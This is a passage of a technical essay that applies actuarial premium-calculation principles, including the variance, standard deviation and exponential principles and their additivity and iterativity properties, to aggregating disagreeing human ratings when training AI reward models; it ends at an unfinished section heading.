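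A developer has more reason than an insurer to insist on monotonicity, which is the Pareto condition from welfare economics applied to ratings. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use a version for rankings, which requires the final ranking to place one reply above another if every rater does. They call this a basic requirement and note that every standard voting method meets it. They also prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of a reply. Because the same weights must score every reply, the weights that best fit the other comparisons can rank a reply above one that every rater preferred to it. So even if the price is monotone, a reward model trained on comparisons may contradict a unanimous preference.

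### Changing the scale

Translation invariance means $H[L + c] = H[L] + c$. An insurer who adds a guaranteed cost of 50 dollars to a policy should raise the premium by 50 dollars. Likewise, if every rater becomes one point less satisfied, the price should rise by one point. Under the average-distance rule, the price of eight 5s and two 2s is 1.08, and lowering every rating by one point, to eight 4s and two 1s, raises it to 2.08.

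The loading then depends on the gaps between raters and not on how satisfied they are overall. One could reasonably want it to depend on both. If the price were the square root of the mean squared complaint, a panel split evenly between complaints of 0 and 1 would get a loading of 0.21, and a panel split evenly between 3 and 4 would get 0.04. A developer might instead want the loading to be higher where people are already badly served.

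The better argument for translation invariance comes from reward models. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed maximum, so a developer who wants complaints has to pick some reference score $c$ and set $L = c - r$. Under translation invariance, changing $c$ shifts every price by the same amount and doesn't affect which reply is chosen. Translation invariance doesn't help if each type of user has a separate unknown constant, as Shirali and colleagues assume.

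Positive homogeneity means $H[cL] = c\,H[L]$ for any positive $c$. Converting a 1-to-5 scale to a 1-to-100 scale in equal steps turns each point into 24.75 points. A's complaints become 24.75, and B's become 0 and 99. The average-distance rule is positively homogeneous, so both prices are multiplied by 24.75. They become 24.75 for A and 35.64 for B, and A still ranks ahead of B.

A loading that grows with the square of the scale can change which reply is chosen. Suppose B's loading was 0.1 on the old scale, which gave B the lower price, at 0.9. On the new scale the loading is about 61, while B's advantage on the mean has grown only from 0.2 to 4.95. The choice switches to A, although the raters' answers are the same. The developer can prevent this by dividing the rule's setting by 24.75. Without positive homogeneity, a setting has no meaning until we know the scale. The property covers only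 a relabelling of the same answers, and people who rate on a 100-point scale may space their scores differently.

Reward-model scores make this harder. A Bradley–Terry score has a unit of a kind, since a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply. But the unit reflects both how consistently raters choose and how much they care. If raters become more careful and choose the better reply more reliably, the scores spread out even if the raters' satisfaction is unchanged. A rule without positive homogeneity could then pick a different reply.

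Insurers disagree about this property. In *Homogeneous Premium Calculation Principles*, Reich explains that if two parties each take half of every claim, each should get half the premium. But he also reports Gerber's later view that the property is unreasonable in practice. One reason, from Tsanakas and Desli, is that claims twice as large can be more than twice as dangerous, because an insurer may be unable to raise the money for very large losses. Insurers can't compromise by pricing in proportion only for small changes of size. Reich proves that if a rule scales in proportion for the factors 2 and 3, it does so for every factor, at least for claims with two possible amounts, such as B, and under a mild continuity condition.

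The insurers' objection doesn't apply to a change of labels, because switching to a 100-point scale leaves nobody worse off, but it could apply to a change in stakes. If a complaint about medical advice represents ten times the harm of a complaint about a joke, a developer might want more than ten times the loading. That developer has to give up positive homogeneity and have the panel report harm in a fixed unit.

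### Two replies that upset different people, or the same people

The next group of properties concerns the price of two replies together, where each rater's complaint is the sum of that rater's complaints about each. For example, a panel of 100 might give two replies to different prompts the same ratings as B, with 20 complaints of 4 and 80 of 0 for each. The mean total complaint is 1.6 regardless of how many raters complain about both. At $\theta = 0.5$, the average-distance rule charges 1.44 for each reply, or 2.88 for the two priced separately.

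| Raters upset by the two replies | Total of 0 | Total of 4 | Total of 8 | Price of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 60 | 40 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Independent groups | 64 | 32 | 4 | 2.62 |
| The same people | 80 | 0 | 20 | 2.88 |

Independent additivity requires $H[L + M] = H[L] + H[M]$ when complaints about the two replies are statistically independent. The average-distance rule fails this requirement because it gives a premium of 2.62 for the two replies together, while their separate premiums add up to 2.88.

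The insurer's reason is that no one should profit from repackaging policies. Venter's *Premium Calculation Implications of Reinsurance Without Arbitrage* gives the example of 100 truck drivers with independent risks. The standard deviation of their combined claims is ten times that of one driver's claims. If loadings were proportional to the standard deviation, the loading per driver would be a tenth as large on a group policy as on an individual one. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) could take on drivers one by one, pass them on as a group, and share out the remaining 90% of the loading as riskless profit.

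Albrecht (1992), in *Premium Calculation Without Arbitrage?*, replied that large insurers really do have lower costs of risk. Suppose claims are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an insurer wants no more than a 1% chance that total claims exceed total premiums. With $n$ policies already sold, the next one needs a loading of

$$2.33\left(\sqrt{n+1} - \sqrt{n}\right)\sigma$$

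This is $2.33\sigma$ for the first policy and about $0.12\sigma$ for the 101st. In Albrecht's view, under strict additivity the insurer would charge each customer as if they were its only one, which would remove much of the benefit of insurance.

Additivity for all pairs drops the condition of independence. Venter's example is a couple with two mobile homes in the same park in Oklahoma, where one storm could hit both. An insurer might want more than twice the single premium, but the couple could buy two policies instead. This requirement is too strong for raters. If a panel has ten people and each of five replies like B upsets a different pair of them, each rater's total complaint is 4. The premium for the five replies together must then be 4, so the premium for each is 0.8, which is the mean and leaves no loading.

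Comonotone additivity requires the prices to add up when no rater is more satisfied than another with one reply and less satisfied with the other:

$$(L_i - L_j)(M_i - M_j) \geq 0 \quad \text{for all raters } i, j$$

The last row of the table meets this condition, and its prices add up. But the average-distance rule doesn't always give prices that add up. If the second reply upsets 50 people, including the 20 upset by the first, its price alone is 3. The two separate prices then sum to 4.44, while the price of both replies together is 4.2.

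Insurers give no discount for pooling comonotone claims, which rise and fall together, because neither offsets the other. They also divide large policies into layers. For example, one layer pays the first 100,000 dollars of a loss and the next pays the rest. These layers are comonotone too, and their prices should add up to the price of the whole policy. Both reasons apply to raters. If the same people dislike both replies, no good experience makes up for a bad one, so a discount is hard to justify. A complaint of 4 can also be divided into four one-point layers, so a comonotone-additive rule can price the share of raters who scored below 5, then the share below 4, and so on, and add up the results.

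Subadditivity requires only that $H[L + M] \leq H[L] + H[M]$. According to Tsanakas and Desli, insurers value it because pooling should bring a benefit and because customers then have no incentive to split their portfolios. They also report the objection that it ignores the danger of holding many policies that depend on one event. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* (Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, 2008) shows that a merger can increase the risk of losses that exceed the capital held if regulators set capital requirements by a subadditive rule. The objection about mergers does not directly apply to a panel, which holds no capital.

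### Should a second burden cost more than the first?

Under subadditivity, adding the second reply never raises the total price by more than that reply's separate price, even if it upsets the same 20 people. Tsanakas and Desli describe a rival set of axioms, from Goovaerts and colleagues, in which the total depends on how the risks are related. It equals the sum of the separate prices when the risks are independent, falls below the sum only when they tend to offset each other, and is at least the sum when they tend to occur together.

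A rule can favour spreading the burden even without this surcharge. Under the average-distance rule, the second reply adds 1.44 to the price if it upsets the same people and 1.12 if it upsets different ones. The two approaches differ in whether a person's second complaint of 4 counts as worse than the first. It probably isn't worse when the complaint is about a joke that falls flat. But if a model repeatedly misunderstands a person's dialect, that person may give up on a service everyone else can use, and the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

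Tsanakas and Desli mention a compromise for insurers, in which prices are subadditive and proportional to size for small portfolios but rise more steeply for large ones. This seems to suit raters too. Occasional disappointments would each add the same amount to the price, but they would add more once they accumulated for the same raters. The developer would have to track each rater's total across replies, because pricing each reply separately gives 2.88 in every row of the table.

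### Splitting a reply

Venter's argument needs a different form here because nobody buys or resells replies. Suppose a reply has two parts, a dinner menu and a list of wines, and raters score each part. The developer can price the parts separately, or add up each rater's complaints and price the total. If the rule isn't additive for these parts, the two methods give different prices. With the numbers in the table, two parts that upset different people have a total price of 2.88 as separate messages and 2.56 as one. Training would then favour combining them, though the words and the annoyed readers are the same. A rule that raises the price when both parts upset the same people would favour spreading such content over several messages. Additivity removes both incentives, which is a good reason to want it when a system can choose how to divide its output.

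The argument applies only where complaints add up, as they can across prompts, turns of a conversation or separately scored qualities. They don't add up in a single overall rating, where someone who hates both the menu and the wines still gives the reply a 1, which is a complaint of 4 rather than 8.

### Pricing group by group

Iterativity concerns a panel divided into groups. Goovaerts and De Vylder, in *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles*, define it as

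$$H[L] = H\big[H[L \mid Y]\big]$$

where $Y$ is some further information, such as the group a rater belongs to. We price the complaints within each group, treat each group's price as the complaint of all its members, and price the result. An iterative rule gives the same answer as pricing everyone at once.

Suppose we divide B's ten raters into two groups of five. If each group contains one of the unhappy raters, the average-distance rule gives both groups a price of 1.44, and the final price is also 1.44. If both unhappy raters are in the same group, that group's price is 2.56, the other's is 0, and the final price is 1.92. The rule therefore isn't iterative, and whoever draws the groups can raise the final price by a third.

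An insurer often knows that its customers include careful and careless drivers without knowing which kind a new customer is. Under an iterative rule, it can price each kind and then the uncertainty between them, or price the mixture directly, and get the same premium. A developer who gets one number from each of several rating companies can likewise combine them into an overall price, provided it also knows how many raters each number represents. But an iterative rule gives the same price however the raters are grouped, and some developers will want the groups to matter. If the two unhappy raters belong to the same minority, 1.92 may be a better price than 1.44, because the loss falls on one group.

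### Spread and the Pigou–Dalton principle

The last property says that more spread should never lower the price. Complaints $M$ are above $L$ in convex order if the two have the same mean and

$$E\big[(L - d)^+\big] \leq E\big[(M - d)^+\big] \quad \text{for every } d$$

where $(L - d)^+$ is the part of a complaint above $d$, or zero if there is none. A rule is monotone in convex order if $H[L] \leq H[M]$ for every such pair. In insurance, $(L - d)^+$ is what a stop-loss policy pays: it covers only the part of a loss above $d$. If one risk has at least as large an expected excess at every threshold, with the same mean, a cautious insurer shouldn't charge less for it.

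Suppose reply D has six complaints of 0 and four of 2. Its mean is 0.8, the same as B's. The average excess over 1 is 0.4 for D and 0.6 for B, and the average excess over 2 is 0 for D and 0.4 for B, so B is above D in convex order. The average-distance rule passes this test because it prices D at 1.28 and B at 1.44.

Welfare economists have the same idea in the Pigou–Dalton principle, a transfer axiom related to the priority view. It favours shifting satisfaction from a better-served rater to a worse-served one, as long as their order doesn't reverse. If one unhappy rater's complaint in B falls from 4 to 3 and one happy rater's rises from 0 to 1, the mean stays at 0.8, but the price under the average-distance rule falls from 1.44 to 1.36. Four such one-point transfers can turn B into D.

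By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, for panels of equal size with the same mean, one set of complaints is above another in convex order exactly when Pigou–Dalton transfers and swaps between raters lead from the first to the second. An anonymous rule is therefore monotone in convex order if and only if no Pigou–Dalton transfer raises its price. The usual version of the principle is stricter and requires each transfer to lower the price. The plain mean fails the strict version because transfers never change it. The average-distance rule also fails. If two of B's raters had complaints of 4 and 2 and moved to 3 and 3, both would stay above the mean and the price wouldn't change.

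The insurer's reason is caution about large losses. A developer doesn't share that caution but can appeal to fairness instead. The fairness argument, like the case for the plain average, assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal. It also assumes that the ratings measure how well the reply serves each person, which they may not do when the question is factual.

Arratia and Gzyl list a broader version, based on stop-loss order, which keeps the condition on excesses but doesn't require equal means. Even this version doesn't rank A against B, because A has the larger average complaint, but no complaint about A exceeds 1, while B's average excess over 1 is 0.6.

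## The variance principle

Convex order doesn't rank A against B, so the choice between them depends on how a rule measures spread and how much it charges for it. The variance principle adds a multiple of the variance to the mean complaint:

$$H[L] = E[L] + \beta\,\text{Var}[L]$$

The developer chooses $\beta$, which can't be negative. Reply A has no variance, so its premium is 1 for every $\beta$. Reply B's premium is $0.8 + 2.56\beta$, so A has the lower premium when $\beta$ exceeds $0.2/2.56$, or about 0.078.

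The price is also an average over raters, in which each complaint counts at face value plus $\beta$ times its squared distance from the mean. B's two unhappy raters are 3.2 points from the mean, and its eight happy raters are 0.8 points away. At $\beta = 0.078$, each complaint of 4 counts as 4.8 and each complaint of 0 counts as 0.05. To choose A under this rule, a developer has to think that the two low scores are about a fifth worse than they look. The happy raters also add to the price because they differ from the mean, and this causes most of the rule's problems.

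### Adding up replies

When complaints about two replies are independent, their covariance is zero. The means and variances then both add, so the price of the two replies together equals the sum of their separate prices. For two replies like B and a panel of 100, with $\beta = 0.1$, that sum is 2.11.

| Raters upset by the two replies | Variance of the total | Price of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 3.84 | 1.98 |
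| Independent groups | 5.12 | 2.11 |
| The same people | 10.24 | 2.62 |

If both replies upset the same 20 people, each person's complaint doubles, and squaring makes the loading four times that of a single reply. A second burden on the same person therefore adds more to the premium than the first, so the variance principle is neither subadditive nor comonotone additive.

Additivity lets an insurer use one setting for every policy. Bühlmann, in *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, starts from the whole company and asks what total premium keeps the risk of ruin below some level $\psi$, given a reserve of $R$. If each year's claims are independent and follow the same distribution, the answer is approximately the variance principle with

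$$\beta = \frac{|\ln \psi|}{2R}$$

With a reserve of 10 million dollars and a 1% limit on the risk of ruin, insuring the house that might produce a 200,000-dollar claim would cost about 2,091 dollars, of which 91 is loading. Because the rule is additive, the insurer can apply the same $\beta$ to each independent policy and still collect the right total. A developer has no reserve from which to calculate $\beta$, so they have to choose it using a judgement about the raters, such as whether a 4 should count as 4.8, and the limits on $\beta$ that keep the rule sensible.

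### Gerber's two objections

Gerber considers the variance principle "not entirely satisfactory", partly because it ignores skewness. Suppose nine raters score two replies. The first gets three 1s and six 4s, and the second gets three 5s and six 2s. Both have a mean complaint of 2 and a variance of 2, so both have a premium of $2 + 2\beta$ for any $\beta$. Gerber regards a loss with a long tail of bad outcomes as more dangerous than a symmetrical one, which would make the first reply worse. This is less obvious for raters, because the first reply fails three people completely but the second leaves six dissatisfied.

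The other, more serious objection is that the price can exceed the largest possible claim. Gerber's premium of 12.5 for a claim of 0 or 10 comes from this rule with $\beta = 0.3$, because the mean is 5 and the variance of 25 adds 7.5. Gerber and Jones (1976) show in *Some Practical Considerations in Connection with the Calculation of Stop-Loss Premiums* that, for a loss of 0 or $Z$ at even odds, the price exceeds $Z$ whenever $Z$ is greater than $2/\beta$.

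On a 1-to-5 scale, the largest possible complaint is 4. If half the panel gives a reply a 5 and the other half gives it a 1, the mean complaint is 2, the variance is 4 and the price is $2 + 4\beta$, which exceeds 4 when $\beta > 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the price is 4.4. A reply that everybody rated 1 has a price of only 4, so the developer would choose it over the reply that half the panel rated 5.

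An even split isn't the worst case. If a share $p$ of raters have the largest possible complaint $m$ and the rest have none, the loading is $\beta m^2 p(1-p)$ and the gap between the mean and the maximum is $m(1-p)$. The price exceeds the maximum when

$$\beta > \frac{1}{mp}$$

On a 1-to-5 scale with nine in ten raters unhappy, $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.278. As $p$ approaches 1, this threshold falls to $1/m$, or 0.25.

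### How large β can safely be

Even when the price stays below the maximum, it can rise when a rating improves. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, give an example with two investments that we can read as two sets of ratings. Four raters give one reply 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another 1, 2, 3 and 5, so three raters score the replies equally and the fourth scores the second higher. With $\beta = 1$, though, the price is 3.75 for the first reply and 4.44 for the second, because the higher score lowers the mean complaint by 0.25 but raises the variance by 0.94.

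To find the settings that avoid this, suppose that one rater out of $n$ has a complaint of $x$, and raise it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The mean rises by $\varepsilon/n$. The variance is the mean squared complaint minus the square of the mean, so it changes by about $2(x - E[L])\,\varepsilon/n$. The price therefore changes by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\Big(1 + 2\beta\,(x - E[L])\Big)$$

This is negative if the rater's complaint is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean. Making such a satisfied rater less happy reduces disagreement in the panel, and the loading falls by more than the average complaint rises. Maccheroni and colleagues derive the same condition for investors, for whom the problem arises when payoffs are far above the average.

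The worst case is a rater with no complaint on a panel where nearly everyone else has the largest one, $m$. Then $x - E[L]$ is close to $-m$, and the price can't fall as long as

$$\beta \leq \frac{1}{2m}$$

The same limit covers large changes, because we can raise the complaints gradually from one set to the other and the price never falls along the way. Above the limit, some large enough panel always breaks the rule. On a 1-to-5 scale the limit is 0.125, so the break-even of 0.078 is inside the safe range. (If ten raters give only whole-number scores, the rule stays monotone a little longer, up to about 0.159.)

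Within the safe range, the loading never exceeds half a point, because the variance on a 1-to-5 scale is at most 4. Suppose some raters give a reply a 1 and all the others give it a 5, while everyone gives the alternative a 4. On the mean alone, the alternative wins once more than 25% of raters are unhappy with the first reply. At $\beta = 0.125$, this threshold falls to about 18%. If only 10% of raters are unhappy, the alternative needs a $\beta$ of about 0.417 to win, which is outside the safe range, so a developer who wants to protect a minority that small needs a different rule.

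Capping the highest ratings before applying the formula allows a larger $\beta$. Maccheroni and colleagues lower the cap until no capped rating is more than $1/(2\beta)$ above the mean of the capped ratings. In their example with $\beta = 1$, the cap is 2.5 for both replies. Both sets of ratings become 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, and both replies have a price of 3.375. *A decomposition of general premium principles into risk and deviation* presents the same method in terms of an insurer's losses. It defines the new price of a loss as the lowest price that the variance principle gives to any loss that is at least as large in every event.

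The repaired rule never lowers a reply's score for pleasing someone more, but it also stops raising the score once the rating is above the cap. The rule is no longer additive either, because the variance is the only loading that is additive for independent losses, never falls as spread increases, and is finite for every loss with a finite variance, as Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*.

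### Using the standard deviation instead

The standard deviation principle charges for the square root of the variance:

$$H[L] = E[L] + c\,\text{SD}[L]$$

B's standard deviation is 1.6, so A has the lower premium once $c$ exceeds $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$. This rule is positively homogeneous, so the break-even value of $c$ stays at 0.125 on a 1-to-100 scale, whereas the developer would have to rescale $\beta$ under the variance principle.

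The standard deviation rule gains this convenience but loses additivity. The total complaint about two independent replies like B has a standard deviation of 2.26, while the separate standard deviations add up to 3.2. At $c = 0.125$, the total premium is 1.88 if the two replies are priced together and 2.00 if they are priced separately. Bühlmann concludes that insurers shouldn't use the rule for individual policies, because the separate premiums would no longer add up to the total the company needs.

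Bühlmann still uses the variance principle at the level of the company. Holding a larger reserve reduces the loading needed for safety, but investors expect a return on that money. The reserve with the lowest total cost gives a total loading proportional to the standard deviation of total claims. Bühlmann then divides that loading among the policies in proportion to their variances. In his example, a company has 5 large risks with a mean claim of 5 and 20 small ones with a mean claim of 1. With a 2% return to investors and a 1% risk of ruin, the premium is 5.89 for each large risk and about 1.04 for each small one. A developer could likewise choose the overall loading first and derive $\beta$ from it. If the average loading over all prompts should be 0.1 and the average variance is 1.25, then $\beta$ is 0.08.

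The standard deviation principle can also exceed the largest possible loss. Gerber and Jones consider a loss of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which costs $p + c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is more than 1 whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

The condition is the same for complaints of 0 or 4. At $c = 0.125$, it requires more than 98.5% of raters to be unhappy. If 99 of 100 raters give a reply a 1 and the last gives it a 5, the price is 4.01. If the last rater also gives it a 1, the price drops to 4.

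No positive $c$ avoids this case on panels of every size, even though it looks rare. In *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, Han, Wang and Wu (2023) study rules that add to the mean a measure of deviation that grows in proportion to the scale. They prove that such a rule can be monotone only if the deviation never exceeds some fixed multiple of the gap between the mean and the largest loss. The average distance from the mean is always less than twice this gap, so the average-distance rule is monotone up to $\theta = 0.5$. For a loss of 0 or 1, the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which has no upper limit. Shrinking the rating scale doesn't help, since it shrinks the standard deviation and the gap by the same factor.

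With a fixed number of raters $n$, the ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the rule is monotone for $c$ up to $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. This allows a $c$ of 0.33 for ten raters but only 0.10 for a hundred. The break-even setting of 0.125 keeps the rule monotone for panels of up to 65 people. A developer who tunes $c$ on a small pilot and then recruits a larger panel could therefore lose monotonicity. The limit on $\beta$ depends on the length of the scale and holds for any number of raters. This matters in practice because Zou and colleagues also consider scores that subtract a deviation from the mean rating in *DARC*.

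Denneberg's *Premium Calculation* proposes replacing the standard deviation with the average distance from the median. This rule is a distortion principle. With a multiplier of at most 1, the premium is monotone and never exceeds the largest claim. B's median complaint is 0, so its average distance from the median is 0.8, and A has the lower premium once the multiplier exceeds 0.25.

### What the variance is still good for

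Under the variance principle, a developer can calculate the price for each reply from only the mean and standard deviation of its ratings, without the individual scores. The variance principle also satisfies the strict version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, unlike the average-distance rule, because every transfer lowers the variance.

The variance principle also approximates the exponential principle, which is additive too but never exceeds the largest complaint. Bühlmann shows that the exponential price with parameter $a$ is roughly $E[L] + \frac{a}{2}\text{Var}[L]$ when $a$ is small, and Gerber notes that the match is exact for normally distributed losses. At B's break-even, $a$ is 0.156 and the exponential price is 1.02, against 1.00 under the variance principle. Most of the difference comes from skewness. The approximation is no longer good at $\beta = 0.5$, where the exponential price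 is 2.46 and the variance price is 2.08.

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) tested both forms in training, but they penalised disagreement between scoring criteria rather than between people. They scored each reply to a medical question on several criteria, standardised the scores, and combined them in different ways. One method subtracted the variance across criteria from the mean, with $\beta = 1$. Another, which they call SoftMin, is the exponential principle applied to satisfaction. They then tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions, and averaged the results over five training runs.

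| Model size (parameters) | Plain mean | Mean minus variance | SoftMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.111 | 0.023 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.217 |

These are scores at the end of training. The variance penalty did much better than the plain mean for the two larger models and worse for the smallest. With $\beta = 1$, the penalized score is monotone only where no criterion scores more than 0.5 above the reply's average. The standard deviation across criteria was about 0.6 when Montero and colleagues trained on the plain mean, so replies that break this condition were probably common. For such a reply, raising the score on its strongest criterion lowers the combined score, which can't happen with SoftMin. This may have contributed to the poor result for the smallest model, but the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with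 the variance penalty and SoftMin.

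## The exponential principle

Under the variance principle, a developer who wants to protect an unhappy 10% of raters needs a $\beta$ so large that a better rating can raise a reply's price. The exponential principle can protect even smaller minorities without this fault. Its price is

$$H[L] = \frac{1}{a}\ln E\big[e^{aL}\big]$$

where $a > 0$ sets how strongly the developer dislikes large complaints. The formula turns each complaint $L$ into $e^{aL}$, which rises more and more steeply, and averages the results over the raters. The logarithm then converts the average back into points on the rating scale.

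### The principle of zero utility

Actuaries derive this formula from the principle of zero utility. Let $u(x)$ be the value an insurer places on gaining $x$ dollars, with $u(0) = 0$. An insurer that charges $P$ for a risk $S$ ends up with $P - S$. The principle sets the premium so that selling the policy is worth exactly as much, on average, as not selling it:

$$E[u(P - S)] = 0$$

Gerber assumes that more money is never worse and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. If every dollar is worth the same, the premium is the mean claim. A cautious insurer might have the exponential utility function $u(x) = (1 - e^{-ax})/a$. The equation then becomes $e^{-aP}E[e^{aS}] = 1$, and solving it for $P$ gives the exponential price.

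We don't need the insurer's utility function to apply the formula to raters. The formula is equivalent to $e^{aP} = E[e^{aL}]$, where $e^{aL}$ measures how bad a complaint $L$ is, and $P$ is the complaint that would be just as bad on average if every rater had it. With most other utility functions, this calculation and the zero-utility equation give different values of $P$.

In the running example, the average of $e^{aL}$ is $e^a$ for reply A and $0.8 + 0.2e^{4a}$ for reply B. The two are equal at $a \approx 0.141$, and A has the lower price above that. We can express $a$ as a judgement about complaints by asking how many times as bad a complaint of 4 is as a complaint of 1, measuring both from no complaint:

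$$k = \frac{e^{4a} - 1}{e^a - 1} = 1 + e^a + e^{2a} + e^{3a}$$

At the break-even, $k$ is 5. More generally, suppose some raters give a reply a 1 and the rest give it a 5, while everyone gives the alternative a 4. The developer prefers the alternative if the share of raters who gave the reply a 1 exceeds $1/k$.

| $a$ | $k$ | Unhappy share at which the choice switches | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|
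| Near 0 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 0.141 | 5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 10 | 10% | 1.66 |
| 1.45 | 100 | 1% | 2.90 |

The variance principle isn't safe to use for the last two rows, but the exponential principle is monotone at every setting because a larger complaint always gives a larger $e^{aL}$.

Gerber and Jones show that the price lies between the mean and the largest complaint. It can't be below the mean because $e^{aL}$ curves upwards, so its average is at least $e^{aE[L]}$. It can't be above the maximum because no rater's $e^{aL}$ is larger than $e^{a \max L}$. Gerber proves that the price rises as $a$ increases, unless all the complaints are equal. For B, the price is 3.84 at $a = 10$, close to the limit of 4.

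For normal losses with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $E[e^{aS}] = e^{a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the exponential principle matches the variance principle exactly at $\beta = a/2$. Ratings on a five-point scale aren't normal, and the exponential price also responds to skewness, which addresses Gerber's objection to the variance. At $a = 1$, a reply with three 1s and six 4s has an exponential price of 3.00, and one with three 5s and six 2s has an exponential price of 2.62, although their variance prices are equal.

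### Why additivity leads to this formula

If complaints $L$ and $M$ about two replies are independent, the average of $e^{a(L+M)}$ is the product of the averages of $e^{aL}$ and $e^{aM}$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the price of the total is the sum of the two prices. For two replies like B, rated by a panel of 100 with $a = 0.141$, each reply has a price of 1 on its own, and the price of the total depends on which raters are upset.

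| Raters upset by the two replies | Price of the total |
|---|---|
| Different people | 1.88 |
| Independent groups | 2.00 |
| The same people | 2.47 |

As with the variance principle, a second complaint from the same person adds more to the price than the first. The exponential principle is therefore neither subadditive nor comonotone additive.

Gerber's 1974 theorem states that, of the premium rules derived from the principle of zero utility, only those with linear or exponential utility are additive for independent risks. The proof begins with a small risk, a claim of $z$ dollars with a low probability $q$. Its premium is close to $-q\,u(-z)$, the probability of the claim times the disutility of losing $z$. Under additivity, the premium for $n$ independent copies must be $n$ times as large.

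Gerber then lets $n$ grow and $q$ shrink while $nq$ stays equal to some $\lambda$. The number of claims approaches a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the premium approaches $-\lambda u(-z)$. This premium has to satisfy the zero-utility equation for every $\lambda$. Comparing the terms in $\lambda^2$, which involve at most two claims, gives

$$u(-2z) = 2u(-z)\,u'(-z) - u''(0)\,u(-z)^2$$

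For every $z$, the disutility of losing $2z$ therefore depends on how $u$ behaves at $z$. Gerber shows that only linear and exponential functions satisfy this condition, with $a = -u''(0)$.

The theorem covers only rules in the zero-utility family. Outside that family, the variance principle and mixtures of exponential prices with different values of $a$ are also additive. Independence is also hard for a panel to satisfy, because a strict rater who scores both replies makes the complaints about them correlated.

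Insurers can again derive the setting $a$ from their reserve. Gerber notes that an insurer that applies the exponential principle to every policy keeps its probability of ruin below $e^{-ax}$, where $x$ is its initial reserve. With a reserve of 10 million dollars and a 1% limit on the probability of ruin, the premium for the house is about 2,094 dollars, 3 dollars more than under the variance principle.

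### Pricing group by group

The exponential principle is also iterative. Suppose we divide B's ten raters into two groups of five, with both unhappy raters in the second. At $a = 0.141$, the first group's price is 0. In the second group, the average of $e^{aL}$ is $0.6 + 0.4e^{4a} = 1.302$, which gives a price of 1.88.

To combine the groups, we replace each rater's complaint with their group's price, 0 or 1.88, and apply the formula again. The exponential undoes the logarithm from the first stage, so the second group contributes 1.302 again and the first contributes 1. Their average is 1.151, which gives a final price of 1, the same as when we price all ten raters together.

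Under the variance principle with $\beta = 0.1$, B's price is 1.056 when all ten raters are priced together. Pricing in stages gives 0 for the first group and $1.6 + 0.1 \times 3.84 = 1.984$ for the second, and then a final price of about 1.090. The staged price is higher because the second group's price already includes a loading, which widens the gap between the groups, and the second stage's loading is calculated from that wider gap.

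Gerber proved in a separate 1974 paper that a zero-utility rule is iterative only if the utility is linear or exponential. Goovaerts and De Vylder extended this in 1979 to a larger family, in which the premium $P$ solves

$$E[v(S - zP)] = v\big((1 - z)P\big)$$

for some increasing function $v$ and a number $z$ between 0 and 1. Setting $z = 1$ gives the zero-utility rules. Setting $z = 0$ gives the mean value principle, which averages $v(S)$ and converts the result back. They found that the only iterative rules in the family are the mean value principles and the zero-utility rules with linear or exponential utility.

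Iterativity alone therefore leaves other choices. The square root of the mean squared complaint is a mean value principle, and it prices B at 1.79 both at once and in stages, but it isn't translation invariant. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove that a translation invariant rule that gives the same result in two stages as in one must be exponential, with the mean and the maximum as limiting cases. The rule must also be monotone, depend only on the overall distribution, and charge something whenever some outcomes bring a loss and none bring a gain. They don't assume that it comes from a utility function.

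Their theorem also allows negative values of $a$, which give a discount for disagreement, so a developer still has to rule those out by requiring a non-negative loading. The theorem assumes that the rule works for every distribution and every way of revealing information in stages. A developer who always uses the same two groups needs a weaker condition, which more rules satisfy.

### Raters from different countries

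Because the rule is iterative, a developer can combine one price from each country where it recruits raters, and correct for a panel that doesn't match the population. If the second group in the example represents a community that makes up 10% of users, the developer gives its price of 1.302 a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and B's price falls from 1 to 0.21.

The formula also separates disagreement within groups from differences between them. Gerber compares the overall premium with the average of the groups' premiums and attributes the difference to variation between the groups. In the example, the average group premium is 0.94, so about 0.14 of B's 0.20 loading comes from disagreement within the second group and 0.06 from differences between the groups. If each group had one unhappy rater, all 0.20 would come from disagreement within the groups.

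However, the total is 0.20 in both cases, so a developer who wants the groups to affect the price must drop the requirement that only the overall distribution matters. Beiglböck and colleagues study a weaker requirement for information that arrives over time. Under a mild continuity condition, the consistent rules apply a distribution-based rule at each stage, which can differ between stages.

For example, a developer could take the plain mean within each group and use the exponential principle with $a = 0.7$ across groups. If both unhappy raters are in the same group, B's group means are 0 and 1.6 and its price is 1.01, so the developer chooses A. If they are in different groups, both means are 0.8 and the developer chooses B.

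Changing only the value of $a$ between stages also makes the result depend on the grouping. *Dynamic Risk Measures* proves this for pricing over time, where the exponential rule is consistent if its aversion parameter is the same at every date. When several reward models score a reply, Zou and colleagues' DARC uses $\beta$ for the spread of scores from one model and $\gamma$ for the spread between models. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were equal and each model supplied the same number of scores on a common scale, the method would reduce to pooling all the scores. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to a reward model that scores the reply low overall.

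### A pessimistic view of the panel

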